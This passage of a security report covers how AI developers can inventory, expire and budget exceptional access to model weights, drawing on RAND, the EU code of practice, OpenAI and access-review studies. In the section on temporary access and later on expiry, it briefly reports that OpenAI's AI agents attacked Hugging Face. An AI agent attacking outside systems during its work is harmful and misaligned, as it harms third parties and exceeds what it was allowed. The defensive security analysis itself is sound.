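The workstation backups in Microsoft's storage account stayed there after both employees had left, and nobody could have decided to delete them without knowing they existed. A developer that wants to delete the copies its exceptions leave behind needs to maintain an inventory of every weight copy, with its location, owner, purpose and end date. Recording the known copies is fairly easy, but the most dangerous copies are often the ones nobody thought to record.

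### What belongs in the inventory

The inventory should cover every copy of the weights, whatever its name or format. This includes the copies engineers make on purpose and the many that software makes in the background.

| Kind of data | Why people overlook it | How to list it |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | Training saves many, and people remember the last one | One entry each |
| Shards, the separate files that together hold one model | No single file is as large as the model | One entry for the set, and another for any shard kept elsewhere |
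| Compressed version | It has a different format and perhaps a quarter of the size | Its own entry, linked to the original |
| Fine-tuned version, which someone has trained further for a task | It has a new name and often a new team | Its own entry, linked to the original |
| Backup | The backup system makes it automatically | Its own entry, with the time the system keeps it |
| Snapshot, a saved image of a whole disk | It carries the name of the disk, not of the model | An entry whenever the disk held weights |
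| Cache, a local copy that speeds up loading | Nobody thinks of it as storage | One entry for each group of machines |
| Crash dump | It looks like an error report | An entry until someone confirms that it holds no weights |

The inventory needs a minimum size for the weight fragments it tracks. RAND considers it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights is useful enough to need protection, so a developer could reasonably ignore fragments smaller than that, or under 10 GB for a 1 TB model. But ten fragments of 9 GB add up to 90 GB, so the threshold should apply to the combined size of all the fragments one person could collect.

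Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original model. The file needs no entry if the original is restricted and already in the inventory. If the original is public, however, a thief needs to steal only the small file, so that file should have its own entry.

For a model in daily use, an entry for each server would soon be out of date, so it makes more sense to list the whole group of servers with its approved maximum. A partner's copy needs an entry too, even if the developer can't inspect it. In that case, the entry should say that the partner reported the copy and the developer has not confirmed it.

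### What a useful record contains

A file name and location are enough to find a copy, but not to decide whether to keep it. The example below shows how the team might have recorded the temporary copy during the hypothetical March migration.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Copy 17 |
| Model and form | Production model, full 16-bit version, 1 TB in 40 files |
| Fingerprint | A hash of each file |
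| Origin | The transfer program made it from copy 3 on 4 March |
| Location | Disk of the transfer machine, old data centre |
| Who can read it | The transfer service account and two named administrators |
| Decryption key | Key 9, which also opens copy 3 |
| Routes out | Uncapped connection to the new site, ordinary internet connection |
| Purpose | Temporary storage during the March migration |
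| Owner | Head of the migration team, with the current holder's name |
| End date | 30 April at the latest |
| Backups | Nightly, kept for 90 days |
| Last confirmed | A search found it on 7 March |

This record shows that the copy, an account that can read it and a fast route out are all in one place. It lists the owner's job title as well as their name, so the responsibility passes to a successor. The backup field shows that the last backup could remain until 29 July, so the backups need their own entry.

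The inventory is itself sensitive, because a thief could use it to find every copy and the accounts that can open each one. A developer can let each team see its own entries and give only a few people the whole list.

### Registration, searches and logged keys

The simplest way to build an inventory is to register each copy when somebody makes it. The person making the copy knows its purpose and when it should be deleted, which nobody can work out later from the file. But a registry that depends on people filling in a form will miss the copy an engineer makes at night during an outage. Registration is more reliable if the only tool that can copy the weights creates the record first and requires an owner and an end date. This fits Nevo and colleagues' SL3 advice to enforce security policies through code wherever feasible, instead of relying on people to follow instructions.

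The tool will still miss copies that other software makes, such as snapshots, so the developer also needs to search its storage and networks, starting from a complete list of machines. At SL2, Nevo and colleagues recommend that every device on the network be visible and trackable. A program can then search each device for very large files and for file formats used for weights.

A developer could scan its storage for copies of weights without reading whole files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, surveyed 198 popular collections of model files on Hugging Face by downloading only the first 8 to 16 MB of one file from each. The files were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer, and GGUF files begin with a description of their contents. A similar scan of a developer's storage could miss crash dumps and encrypted archives, which have no such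 description to find.

Searches also miss short-lived copies. A weekly search has only a 29 percent chance of finding a copy that exists for two days. The account that runs the search can be a risk too, since permission to read the start of every file usually includes permission to read the rest. If the account can reach every copy and the open internet, the developer has created a new way to copy the weights in bulk. It is safer to run the search separately inside each storage system and export only the results.

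If the developer encrypts every stored copy and keeps the decryption keys in a central service that logs each request, it can detect use of a copy that nobody has registered or found. A duplicate of an encrypted file is also encrypted, so anyone who wants to use it has to request the key. A request from an unfamiliar machine can lead the security team to the unknown copy. Nevo and colleagues already require a key management system at SL2, along with a log that people can add to but not edit. At SL4 they want hardware to prevent editing.

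Such a log cannot show an encrypted copy that nobody opens. It may also be ambiguous when several copies share a key. Copies 3 and 17 both use key 9, so a request for that key doesn't by itself identify the file. Decrypted copies are a more serious gap, because a program that has received the key can save the weights unencrypted, and people can then use that file without the key service.

Closing this gap requires control over the machine that decrypts the weights. In the strict version that RAND describes at SL4, a protected part of the processor generates the key and never releases it. That part runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and the code can output the model's answers but not its weights.

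| Method | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Purpose, owner and end date | Copies made without the approved tool |
| Search | Copies that people forgot or never knew about | Unlisted machines, disguised files and short-lived copies |
| Logged keys | Actual use, including use of unknown copies | Decrypted copies and encrypted copies that nobody opens |

The methods work best together because comparing their results can reveal problems. A file that the search finds but that is missing from the registry may be an unapproved workaround. A registered copy that nobody has opened for months may no longer be needed.

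### Why a hash misses a converted copy

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, while changing a single byte produces a completely different one. Comparing hashes is therefore a good way to find exact duplicates, even when they have misleading names.

Copies of model weights are sometimes mislabeled. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, used public checkpoints from successive stages of training and required each to have a different hash. A widely mirrored version of Pythia-2.8B failed this check because checkpoints with different labels had identical contents. A similar mistake in a developer's storage could leave its current model under the label of an obsolete one. A reviewer might then judge the copy harmless, but comparing hashes would reveal the mistake.

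File hashes don't help find a copy once someone has converted it. Reducing 16-bit weights to 4 bits changes the contents throughout, and even packing the same weights into an archive changes the file's hash. A security team could try to calculate the hashes of likely 4-bit versions in advance and search for those, but Liu and Tsai's results suggest that the search would miss many 4-bit copies.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate published 4-bit files from four collections whose publishers had disclosed how they made them. Using only the disclosed information, they reproduced none of the files exactly. The disclosures left out a setting that affects how the conversion program rounds some calculations and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the network. With these details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86, a common type of processor, and five of eight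 on arm64, another type. They also had to use the publishers' own calibration data, because recalculating it gave a different result.

Liu and Tsai studied whether outsiders can verify published models and did not test searches for stray copies. A team searching for copies would face the same difficulty, though, because each unknown setting multiplies the number of hashes it would have to list. Liu and Tsai also found one setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A developer could build that setting into an approved conversion tool and register the hash of each result. This would cover official conversions but not someone's quick experiment with different software.

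Other clues can fill part of the gap:

- **Size.** A 1 TB model with 16-bit weights takes up about 500 GB at 8 bits and 250 GB at 4 bits. A search can flag files near those sizes, but it should also add up the files in each folder, because 50 shards of 5 GB look unremarkable one at a time. Large datasets will cause false alarms.
- **Lineage.** A record of which copy came from which lets a reviewer trace all the descendants of a checkpoint. Liu and Tsai mention a draft internet standard that records a hash of the original weights, one of the compressed file and one of the conversion tool. It works only for conversions that somebody records.
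- **Access logs.** To convert a model, a program has to read it. If the logs show seven complete reads of a checkpoint in a week and six were servers starting up, someone should explain the seventh.

A search program could also compare the weights themselves. A 4-bit version is a rounded form of the original, so most of its values should be close to the original ones at the same positions. Instead of the whole model, the program could use a random sample of 10,000 weights, which takes up about 20 KB. A 1 TB model has 500 billion weights. Encrypting the copy or rearranging its contents can defeat the comparison, so it works better for finding forgotten copies than deliberately hidden ones.

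### Estimating how many copies are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many copies are missing from both. Suppose a registry lists 40 copies and a search finds 30, of which 24 are also in the registry. The search found 60 percent of the registered copies. If it found the same share of all copies, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different copies, so four would be missing from both.

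| | In the registry | Not in the registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Missed by the search | 16 | 4 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 10 (estimated) | 50 (estimated) |

The two lists contain 46 different copies, which leaves an estimated four in neither. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count fish by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. If the first list has n₁ items, the second has n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

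N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about five copies in either direction. Since 46 copies are already known, the plausible range is roughly 46 to 55, but only if the method's assumptions hold.

The most important assumption is that a copy missing from the registry is as easy for the search to find as any other. In practice, whatever keeps a copy out of the registry often hides it from the search too. An engineer who sets up a test machine without telling anyone probably won't register the copy on it, and the search won't reach the machine if it isn't on the list of devices. If there are 20 such copies besides the estimated 50, the registry still lists 40, the search still finds 30 and the overlap is still 24, so the estimate stays at 50 although the true total is 70. The developer would think that both the registry and the search had missed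 four copies, when they had missed 24.

A search guided by the registry has the same weakness. It will find most of the registered copies and few others, which makes the inventory seem almost complete.

Mistakes in the lists can make the estimate too high. If eight of the 16 registered copies that the search missed no longer exist, only 32 registered copies remain and the corrected estimate falls to 40. If the search finds four converted copies and the team fails to match them to their registry entries, the overlap drops from 24 to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. The team should therefore check the unmatched entries by hand before calculating the estimate.

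The key service's log can be used to check the estimate of 50 copies. If that estimate is right, the registry and the search have together found 92 percent of all copies. If the log then reveals ten copies in use and three are in neither list, the 92 percent figure is probably too high, because a result that bad would occur only about 4 percent of the time if the figure were correct. The security team could also put harmless dummy files in randomly chosen places and count how many the search finds. Neither test covers decrypted copies on machines that nobody knows about, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum once the lists are clean.

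### What RAND recommends

In their 2024 RAND report, Nevo and colleagues allow untracked copies at SL2 as long as the developer prevents or regularly searches for any that break the storage rules, but they don't say how often to search. Yet in their summary of the same level, they call centralising all copies in a limited number of monitored systems a critical component, because many other controls depend on it. A developer that followed only the detailed list could miss that advice.

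SL3 restricts weights to a few central locations, which may include separate copies for training, research and production. This makes a search for copies much easier to interpret, because any weights found outside the approved locations are a problem, whoever put them there.

RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers the protection of AI systems from design to operation. It gives developers a catalogue of security controls and a tool that selects from it based on their answers to its questions. The full catalogue explicitly recommends a centralised inventory "for production ML [machine learning] models", with rules about who may access it. Read literally, this leaves out research versions, old checkpoints and temporary copies, which exceptions tend to leave behind. The shorter list of weight controls on the main deployment page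 of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* omits the recommendation.

The same catalogue recommends regular backups of the weights and lists model theft among the threats they reduce. Backups help a developer recover from damage or deletion, but each one gives a thief another copy to steal. A developer that follows this advice needs to include the backups in the inventory. The catalogue recommends using hashes to detect tampering, which is easier than finding unknown copies because the developer already knows which file to check.

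### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes a similar idea for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Many large developers have signed the code, which commits them to being accountable for all stored copies of unreleased model parameters (weights). The listed measure is "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".

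That wording is broader than RAND's production inventory, but a list of locations can be complete without showing how many copies each one holds, or giving an owner, purpose or end date for them. A signatory could list the transfer machine in the example and still not know why copy 17 was there. But the stated objective covers all copies, so a list of machines alone might not satisfy it.

Several other measures in the security appendix affect exceptions:

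| Measure for unreleased weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Copying to a test machine that the company manages need not raise an alert |
| Explicit approval for each person and program with access, checked at least every six months | Unneeded access can last almost six months between checks |
| Security review of the software interfaces to the weights, and methods such as output limits | No figure for the limit |
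| A limit on how many people have "non-hardened" access | No number |
| Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep its contents | Each signatory has to decide what use is legitimate |

Access is non-hardened when the interface lacks protections such as output limits, so an engineer who reads a checkpoint directly under an exception would have non-hardened access. RAND's SL3 list, unlike the Code, gives maximum numbers.

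The Code's security commitment applies until the developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. This gives signatories a practical reason to keep an inventory after they retire a model, since they can't show they have deleted every copy without knowing where the copies were. In the same passage, "unreleased" seems to mean that the public cannot download the weights, which would include the weights of a model sold through an interface. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

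Signing the code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

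A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcement. Signatories may replace a listed measure, including the registry, with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. The full reports go to that office and the public gets summaries at most, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a particular developer keeps a registry.

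### Decoy copies

A decoy might reveal that somebody is searching the storage system for weights to steal, which an inventory won't do. RAND's SL3 list includes honeypots, which are systems or files meant to attract attackers and alert the security team. One of its examples is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has permission to use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, so any access is suspicious.

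RAND also reports that honeypots are controversial and that many experts believe they don't work, but it doesn't give the experts' reasons or any test results. One plausible reason is that a decoy catches only a thief who is searching. Someone who controls the forgotten transfer account may already know where the real copy is and go straight to it.

Even if a thief searches at random, the chance of opening a decoy depends on how many real copies there are. With five decoys and 46 real copies, a thief who opens three files has a 27 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. If the developer has cut the real copies to five, the chance is 92 percent. Decoys therefore work better after a developer has centralised its weights, which may be one reason to place decoys at SL3. These figures assume that the thief can't tell the files apart, but a careful attacker might notice that nobody has accessed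 a supposed production model for a year.

Decoys also complicate the inventory. If it lists them, anyone who obtains it knows which files to avoid, but if it omits them, the search will keep reporting them as unregistered copies. RAND wants most employees not to know about the decoys or be able to look up which ones are in use, so a few members of the security team would need a separate list to dismiss those reports and exclude the decoys from the coverage estimate.

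A developer could settle the dispute for its own systems at little extra cost. RAND's SL3 list already includes testing by skilled outsiders who attack the company's defences, using employee credentials to imitate an insider. The security team could record how often these testers open a decoy before they reach the real weights, and whether the decoy's alert arrives in time to stop them.

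## Expiry, renewal and review

The team in the March migration could have recorded 30 April as the deadline for deleting copy 17 and still had the copy in July, because nothing enforced the date. Automatic expiry ends access unless somebody asks to keep it, whereas a review leaves access in place unless a reviewer removes it. The difference matters most for forgotten exceptions, which nobody will ask to keep. Expiry can still fail if it covers only part of an exception or if people can renew their access too easily.

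### The four parts of an exception

An exception usually has four parts, which can end at different times. The permission is a rule that lets an account read the weights. The credential is the key, token or password that proves someone may use the account. The route is the network connection the weights can travel over, and the copy is any weights the engineer has saved.

| Part | How it might end | What remains if only this part ends |
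|---|---|---|
| Permission | The access system withdraws it after 48 hours | The account, the route and any copy the engineer saved |
| Credential | The token stops working after 12 hours | The permission, which the account can use again once it gets a new token |
| Route | A timer removes the firewall rule | A readable copy, which can leave by the next connection someone opens |
| Copy | A program deletes the file | The permission to read the original again, and a route to send it over |

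Permission to read the weights is separate from the credential used to do it. A security team that replaces a service account's key every month makes a stolen key less useful, but the account can still read the weights for as long as before. A signed download link, like the one Microsoft extended to 2051, combines the permission and the credential, so removing an engineer from the list of people who can read the bucket doesn't cancel a link she has already made.

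Some credential limits are very short. At SL2, RAND wants people with sensitive access to use a hardware security key for every action, or at least for any action more than about 60 seconds after the key was last used. This makes it harder for a thief to misuse an unlocked laptop, but it doesn't shorten how long the owner's permission lasts.

After one part of an exception ends, the others can still combine with those of a later exception. For example, an engineer's permission might expire on time in April while her copy of the model stays on a shared test machine. In June, a colleague who doesn't know about the copy gets a fast connection from the same machine to move a dataset. Anyone who can log in to the machine can then send the model out. It is safer to create all four parts with one request and end them with one timer.

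### Temporary access on request

With temporary access on request, nobody can read the weights by default. An engineer who needs to read them names the model and the job, and if the approvers agree, the system gives her permission for a set number of hours. If she needs six four-hour sessions a year, her account can read the weights for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.3 percent. A thief who steals her password will probably have to wait for a session or get a request approved.

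OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a system called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the approvers set by the policy for that resource. More than one person must approve access to research storage that contains model weights. For sensitive resources, the permission ends after a specified period unless someone renews it. OpenAI doesn't give the length of that period, the number of approvers or the share of grants that staff renew.

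OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions. When an engineer searches for a resource, the model suggests a role that grants access to it, so that she doesn't have to rely on a broad role, which is a common cause of excess access. The engineer checks the suggestion when she makes the request, and an approver sometimes checks it again. OpenAI published no figures on how often the suggestions were wrong.

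AccessManager's time limit applies to the permission. OpenAI also blocked outgoing connections by default and kept a list of approved destinations, but did not say whether entries expire. It kept the expected configuration of its infrastructure in code, and software enforced that configuration on every change, usually several times a day. A developer with such a system could give a firewall rule an end date and have the software remove the rule at the first run after that date. OpenAI did not say what happens to copies that staff save while they have access. It wrote that exceptions with compensating controls (other safeguards that make up for the missing one) are in some cases "vital", but did not explain how they end.

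OpenAI has since published less about expiry. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* promises regular review of who can use the interfaces to unreleased weights, but gives no interval and mentions neither AccessManager nor expiring grants. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, lists changes to the company's research environments. One aim was to "reduce standing privileges", permissions that people or programs hold all the time. Evidently, some standing privileges still existed two years after OpenAI described AccessManager, though they may not have included access to weights.

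### RAND's rule against persistent access

At SL3, RAND recommends that no one have persistent access. For example, staff should work with code through a web page instead of downloading it to their own machines, and they should have to renew their permissions periodically. This prevents leftover copies as well as limiting how long permissions last. RAND doesn't specify how often permissions should be renewed. Even at SL2, it expects the security team to track who has access to what and to remove unnecessary permissions frequently.

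RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 applies to changes to the interface's code but not to requests for access. An attacker who controlled the laptops of an engineer and two approvers could therefore get a 48-hour grant through the normal process in a system like AccessManager, even at three in the morning.

A developer could add a similar wait to requests it can plan for, such as those for a migration, and notify every approver when the wait begins. It would also have to review the list of people who may request access, because being on that list is a standing privilege even if each grant lasts only a few hours.

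### Emergency access with review afterwards

An engineer dealing with an outage can't wait 24 hours. Hospitals have the same problem, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) calls their emergency overrides, or "break-glass" access, a recognised clinical requirement.

For model weights, the procedure might work like this:

1. The engineer on call opens a sealed credential, which alerts the security team and starts a four-hour timer.
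2. The system records every file she reads and everything she sends out.
3. When the timer ends, the system withdraws her permission and replaces the credential.
4. On the next working day, someone who was not involved checks the record, finds any copies and has them deleted.
5. If she still needs access, she makes an ordinary request.

The later review may deter a doctor from looking up a neighbour's records, because the hospital can find out and dismiss him. It gives much less protection against someone stealing a model, because the theft takes minutes and nobody can reverse it the next morning. An emergency procedure for weights should therefore waive as few restrictions as possible. An engineer with a damaged checkpoint needs permission to read it, but she seldom needs a fast connection to the outside. If RAND's cap of 400 KB an hour stays in force, only 1.6 MB can leave during her four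 hours.

RAND leaves little room for one person to use emergency access alone. Besides the security review before sensitive actions, its SL3 list requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, with no "force submit" button to bypass them. A developer could come close to this by keeping a security reviewer on call along with the engineer. The two could approve a narrow emergency grant within minutes, as long as the reviewer can refuse it.

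### Destroying the decryption key

Destroying a decryption key also disables encrypted copies that nobody has found. Without the key, the weights can't be decrypted, because trying every possible 256-bit key would take far too long.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that weights have to be online to be of much use. The working copies therefore need a key that lasts, but a developer can give each exception its own key. In the March migration, copy 17 shared a key with copy 3, so destroying that key would have disabled both. If the transfer program had encrypted copy 17 with its own key, the team could have destroyed that key on 30 April without affecting anything else. This would also have made the nightly backups of copy 17 unreadable that day, instead of leaving them usable until 29 July.

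This works only if nobody can recover the key. Administrators often keep backups of keys, or allow a waiting period in which they can undo a deletion. At SL5, RAND forbids any system for recovering keys to the weights, so anyone who loses a key loses the data for good. A copy made under an exception is not the model's only copy, so the worst result of destroying its key too early is that someone has to make another one.

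Machines that have already loaded the model can hold the decrypted weights, and perhaps the key, in memory until someone restarts them. The team should therefore restart these machines when it destroys the key.

Destroying the key has no effect on weights that someone has already saved in decrypted form. If the decrypted copy is still on a company machine, the key service's log shows which machines requested the key, and therefore where to search. If the copy has left the company, the team can't expire, revoke or delete it, and has to treat the case as a possible theft.

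A record of how much data left the machine during the exception then helps the team judge whether someone copied the model. For the 1 TB model used earlier, a tenth of a 4-bit version takes up 25 GB. If only 2 GB left during the whole exception, it probably did not include a usable model. If 300 GB left and nobody can account for it, the team should assume the model was copied, even if every permission expired on time.

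### A university's published rules

AI developers have not published their full procedures for exceptions, but Kean University in New Jersey has published its own. Its *IAM Exception & Compensating Controls SOP*, dated February 2026, covers departures from the university's identity and access management (IAM) rules, including exceptions for service accounts and privileged access.

| Step | Kean's rule |
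|---|---|
| Request | State the reason, the duration (at most 12 months) and the compensating controls |
| Approval | The system's owner, the head of access management, the risk team and the security chief; for privileged access, also the chief information officer |
| Start | Only after staff have checked that the compensating controls work |
| Monitoring | Weekly, or continuously for high-risk exceptions |
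| Review | Monthly for high-risk exceptions |
| Renewal | Never automatic |
| Closure | Restore the old settings, remove the compensating controls, update the register and close the ticket |

Kean University's *Exception Management Policy* requires staff who want to renew an exception to submit a new request, with an updated risk analysis, at least 30 days before the exception ends. Information Security also checks the register of exceptions every quarter. Most of this would suit an AI developer, but the notice period wouldn't work for exceptions that last 30 days, because staff would have to request renewal on the day the exception began.

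Kean's closure steps would need changing for weights because they don't cover copies, which matter less when the exception concerns a password rule. The team should also keep monitoring until it has deleted or disabled every copy, and then remove the monitoring along with the other compensating controls.

Third, Kean University measures success by counting expired exceptions, and aims for zero. This suggests that an exception can stay open past its end date until somebody acts. Staff could also reach zero by renewing every exception, so a developer should count renewals too, especially since Kean sets no maximum number of them.

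### How renewal stretches a time limit

A 30-day grant lasts 30 days only if nobody renews it. Suppose staff renew each grant with probability p whenever it comes up, regardless of its age. The grant certainly lasts for one period. It lasts for another with probability p, for one more with probability p², and so on. The average number of periods is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A 30-day grant therefore lasts 30 ÷ (1 − p) days on average.

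| Chance of renewal each time | Average life of a 30-day grant | Share still open after 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 days | None |
| 50% | 60 days | 0.02% |
| 80% | 150 days | 7% |
| 90% | 300 days | 28% |
| 95% | 600 days | 54% |
| 99% | 3,000 days | 89% |

If 90 percent of exceptions are renewed each time they expire, a 30-day exception lasts about ten months on average. A developer that approves four new exceptions a month would eventually have about 40 open at once, but a manager who looked only at the approval forms would see no term longer than 30 days. With Kean's 12-month maximum, the same renewal rate would give an average life of ten years.

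Grants can last even longer on average if some are easier to renew than others. Suppose staff renew half of the grants 80 percent of the time and the other half 98 percent of the time. The average renewal chance for a new grant is 89 percent, which gives 273 days under the formula. But the first group lasts 150 days on average and the second lasts 1,500, so the true average is 825 days. A developer should therefore measure how long its grants actually last and look closely at the oldest.

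Shortening the grant period helps less than it seems to. Seven-day grants would last 70 days on average if staff still renewed them 90 percent of the time, but the weekly renewal rate would be higher, because a job with six months of work left will still need access next week. Approvers would also have four times as many requests to read, and would probably read each one less carefully.

A maximum number of renewals limits the length of a grant without relying on the approvers' judgement. With at most three renewals, no 30-day grant can last longer than 120 days, and the average at a 90 percent renewal rate falls from 300 days to 103. An engineer who needs more time has to apply again from the beginning. This limits the engineer's total access only if the new application goes to different people, who can see the history and ask why the job isn't finished.

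### Whether reviewers remove access

Many companies have to review their employees' access at regular intervals, and they seem to remove very little of it. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8 percent. They compared this with a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked only 1.2 percent of the permissions they examined.

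If both figures applied to the same company, and reviewers revoked only excessive permissions, each review would catch about one excessive permission in 19. An excessive permission would last 19 months on average with monthly reviews, nine and a half years at the six-month interval in the EU's code, and 19 years with annual reviews. These estimates are rough because one figure is expert opinion and the other comes from a single case. But even if the experts overestimated excess access several times over, reviewers would still have missed most of it.

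Baumer and colleagues describe reviewers facing the same uneven blame that discourages an engineer from deleting an old account. A reviewer who wrongly revokes access takes the blame alone, but one who wrongly approves it shares the blame with everyone who approved it before. Reviewers may also have to judge permissions whose names they don't understand, and large organisations may have hundreds of thousands to check. Some organisations don't finish one review before the next begins.

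People may do much better with a short list and clear information. In an experiment, Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictitious marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. Students whose forms had no pre-filled answers took 26 minutes on average. About 21 percent of the permissions they kept were excessive, compared with 50 percent at the start. On those averages, they removed roughly three quarters of the excessive permissions.

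These students still approved 57.8 percent of the permissions when 50 percent was correct. They had no colleagues to upset and risked no blame, so those pressures can't be the whole explanation. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to leave things as they are.

Two other groups saw a form with an answer already selected. When that answer was to revoke, students revoked about 77 permissions on average, compared with 67 or 68 without a preselected answer. But their decisions were not significantly more accurate, since they also revoked more permissions that people needed. When the preselected answer was to approve, students finished in 19 minutes and were about as accurate as the group with no preselected answer. A preselected answer can therefore change how much access reviewers remove without making their decisions more accurate.

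The experiment doesn't test automatic expiry, because every student had to submit an answer. In a real company, a forgotten exception may have no owner to answer for it. Automatic expiry would still close it, whereas a review by inattentive managers probably wouldn't.

Renewals can also be approved out of habit if they take only one click. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what AI agents may do, found that participants became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the check when they were short of time. It warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which is a problem for systems that predict future permissions from past decisions. A program that renewed access because managers had always approved it could be repeating decisions they made out of fatigue.

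A developer with 40 exceptions can avoid much of this. The renewal form could show when the log last recorded use of the access and include a question about what remains of the original job. The experts Baumer and colleagues interviewed also recommended grouping related decisions. A reviewer could decide once whether a migration was over. If it was, the system could at the same time revoke the migration's permissions and credentials, close its routes and delete its copies of the weights.

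Reviews are hard to evaluate because there is no record of which exceptions should have ended. The security team could partly test the reviewers by adding a few harmless exceptions for jobs that have plainly ended. If reviewers renew eight out of ten of these, they are probably also renewing many real exceptions that should have ended.

### Outages caused by expiry

Engineers may object that automatic expiry will eventually stop something important at a bad moment. Microsoft's history partly supports them. The company stopped replacing signing keys after an outage, and someone extended one of its expired download links by 30 years. An expiry that surprises people can leave a company with less protection than before.

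The number of unexpected interruptions depends on the number of renewals. With four new exceptions a month and a 90 percent renewal rate, 30-day grants need about 36 renewals a month. If staff forget 1 percent of those, work stops about four times a year. If grants ran for 90 days and exceptions lasted just as long on average, counting renewals, there would be about nine renewals a month and one interruption a year. However, a grant that staff have forgotten about could stay open for up to three months instead of one.

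Most of these interruptions can be short if the system takes the reversible steps first. It could withdraw the permission and close the route on the end date, then wait a week before destroying the key. If a job fails during that week, an approver can restore its access within minutes. Nobody can read the leftover copy in the meantime, provided the system has also blocked requests for the key and cleared any decrypted weights from the machines.

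It also helps if the system warns the owner and the owner's manager a week before the end date and again the day before, and ends access on a Tuesday morning instead of a Friday night. The on-call engineer could also be allowed to extend a grant once, by 24 hours, so that somebody under pressure to get a job running again would have a quick option that doesn't last for decades.

A sensible rule permanently allows access for the service accounts that load a model for customers. Their credentials should change often and automatically, but ending their permission on a fixed date would endanger the product without closing any exception. If ending an exception interrupts the product, the product has come to depend on access that was meant to be temporary, and it is better to find this out after a month than after two years.

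Removing a lot of access at once is much more disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all runs of its frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August many workloads were still waiting. These were computing jobs, not exceptions to weight access, but the pause illustrates how disruptive it is to check everything in a hurry after something has gone wrong. With regular expiry, a team makes the same kind of decision about a few exceptions at a time, while the engineers who asked for them can still explain what they were for.

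## Exception budgets

An exception budget is a fixed cap on the number of exceptions open at once, or on the total copies, people, time or data they may use. Expiry dates limit how long each exception lasts, but not how many are open together. A developer could still have about 40, as in the renewal example, even if each was approved for a good reason. Under a budget, approving one request leaves less room for the next, so the approver has a reason to ask which old exceptions could end.

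### What a budget can count

| Unit | Example of a cap | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions | Six per team | The number that staff must track and review | How much access each one gives |
| People | 20 who can copy weights | The number of people a thief could bribe or impersonate | How much each person can take |
| Copies | Three temporary copies per migration | The number of places to protect | Who can read each copy |
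| Days | 60 exception-days a quarter | The time during which direct access is open | Theft that takes only minutes |
| Data | 5 GB a year | The amount that can leave | Copies that stay inside the company |

An exception-day is one exception open for one day. A team with a budget of 60 exception-days a quarter could open six exceptions for ten days each, or keep one open for two months. If the team were instead limited to six exceptions open at once, with no cap on days, it could use about 540 exception-days a quarter.

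Only the cap on data directly limits how much a thief can take, and only if it covers every route out. This cap can't work for a migration, which has to move the whole model, so a migration needs caps on the number of copies and days instead.

### Research on risk budgets

In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a budget for access to classified documents, measured in tokens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes one token as the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would use more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quoted JASON's view that showing someone a document on a secure terminal is inherently less risky than handing over a paper copy. Mediated access to weights relies on the same distinction.

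Cheng and colleagues developed the idea in 2007 by adding a middle zone between allowing and refusing access, where users could spend risk tokens on extra access. People with higher clearance received more tokens. Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, object that someone with high clearance could still do considerable damage within their budget. In their own scheme, users also spend from their budget to use their ordinary permissions, and spend more for access outside their normal role. Someone with permission to read a whole database could then open only as many records as their budget covered, which would prevent bulk copying.

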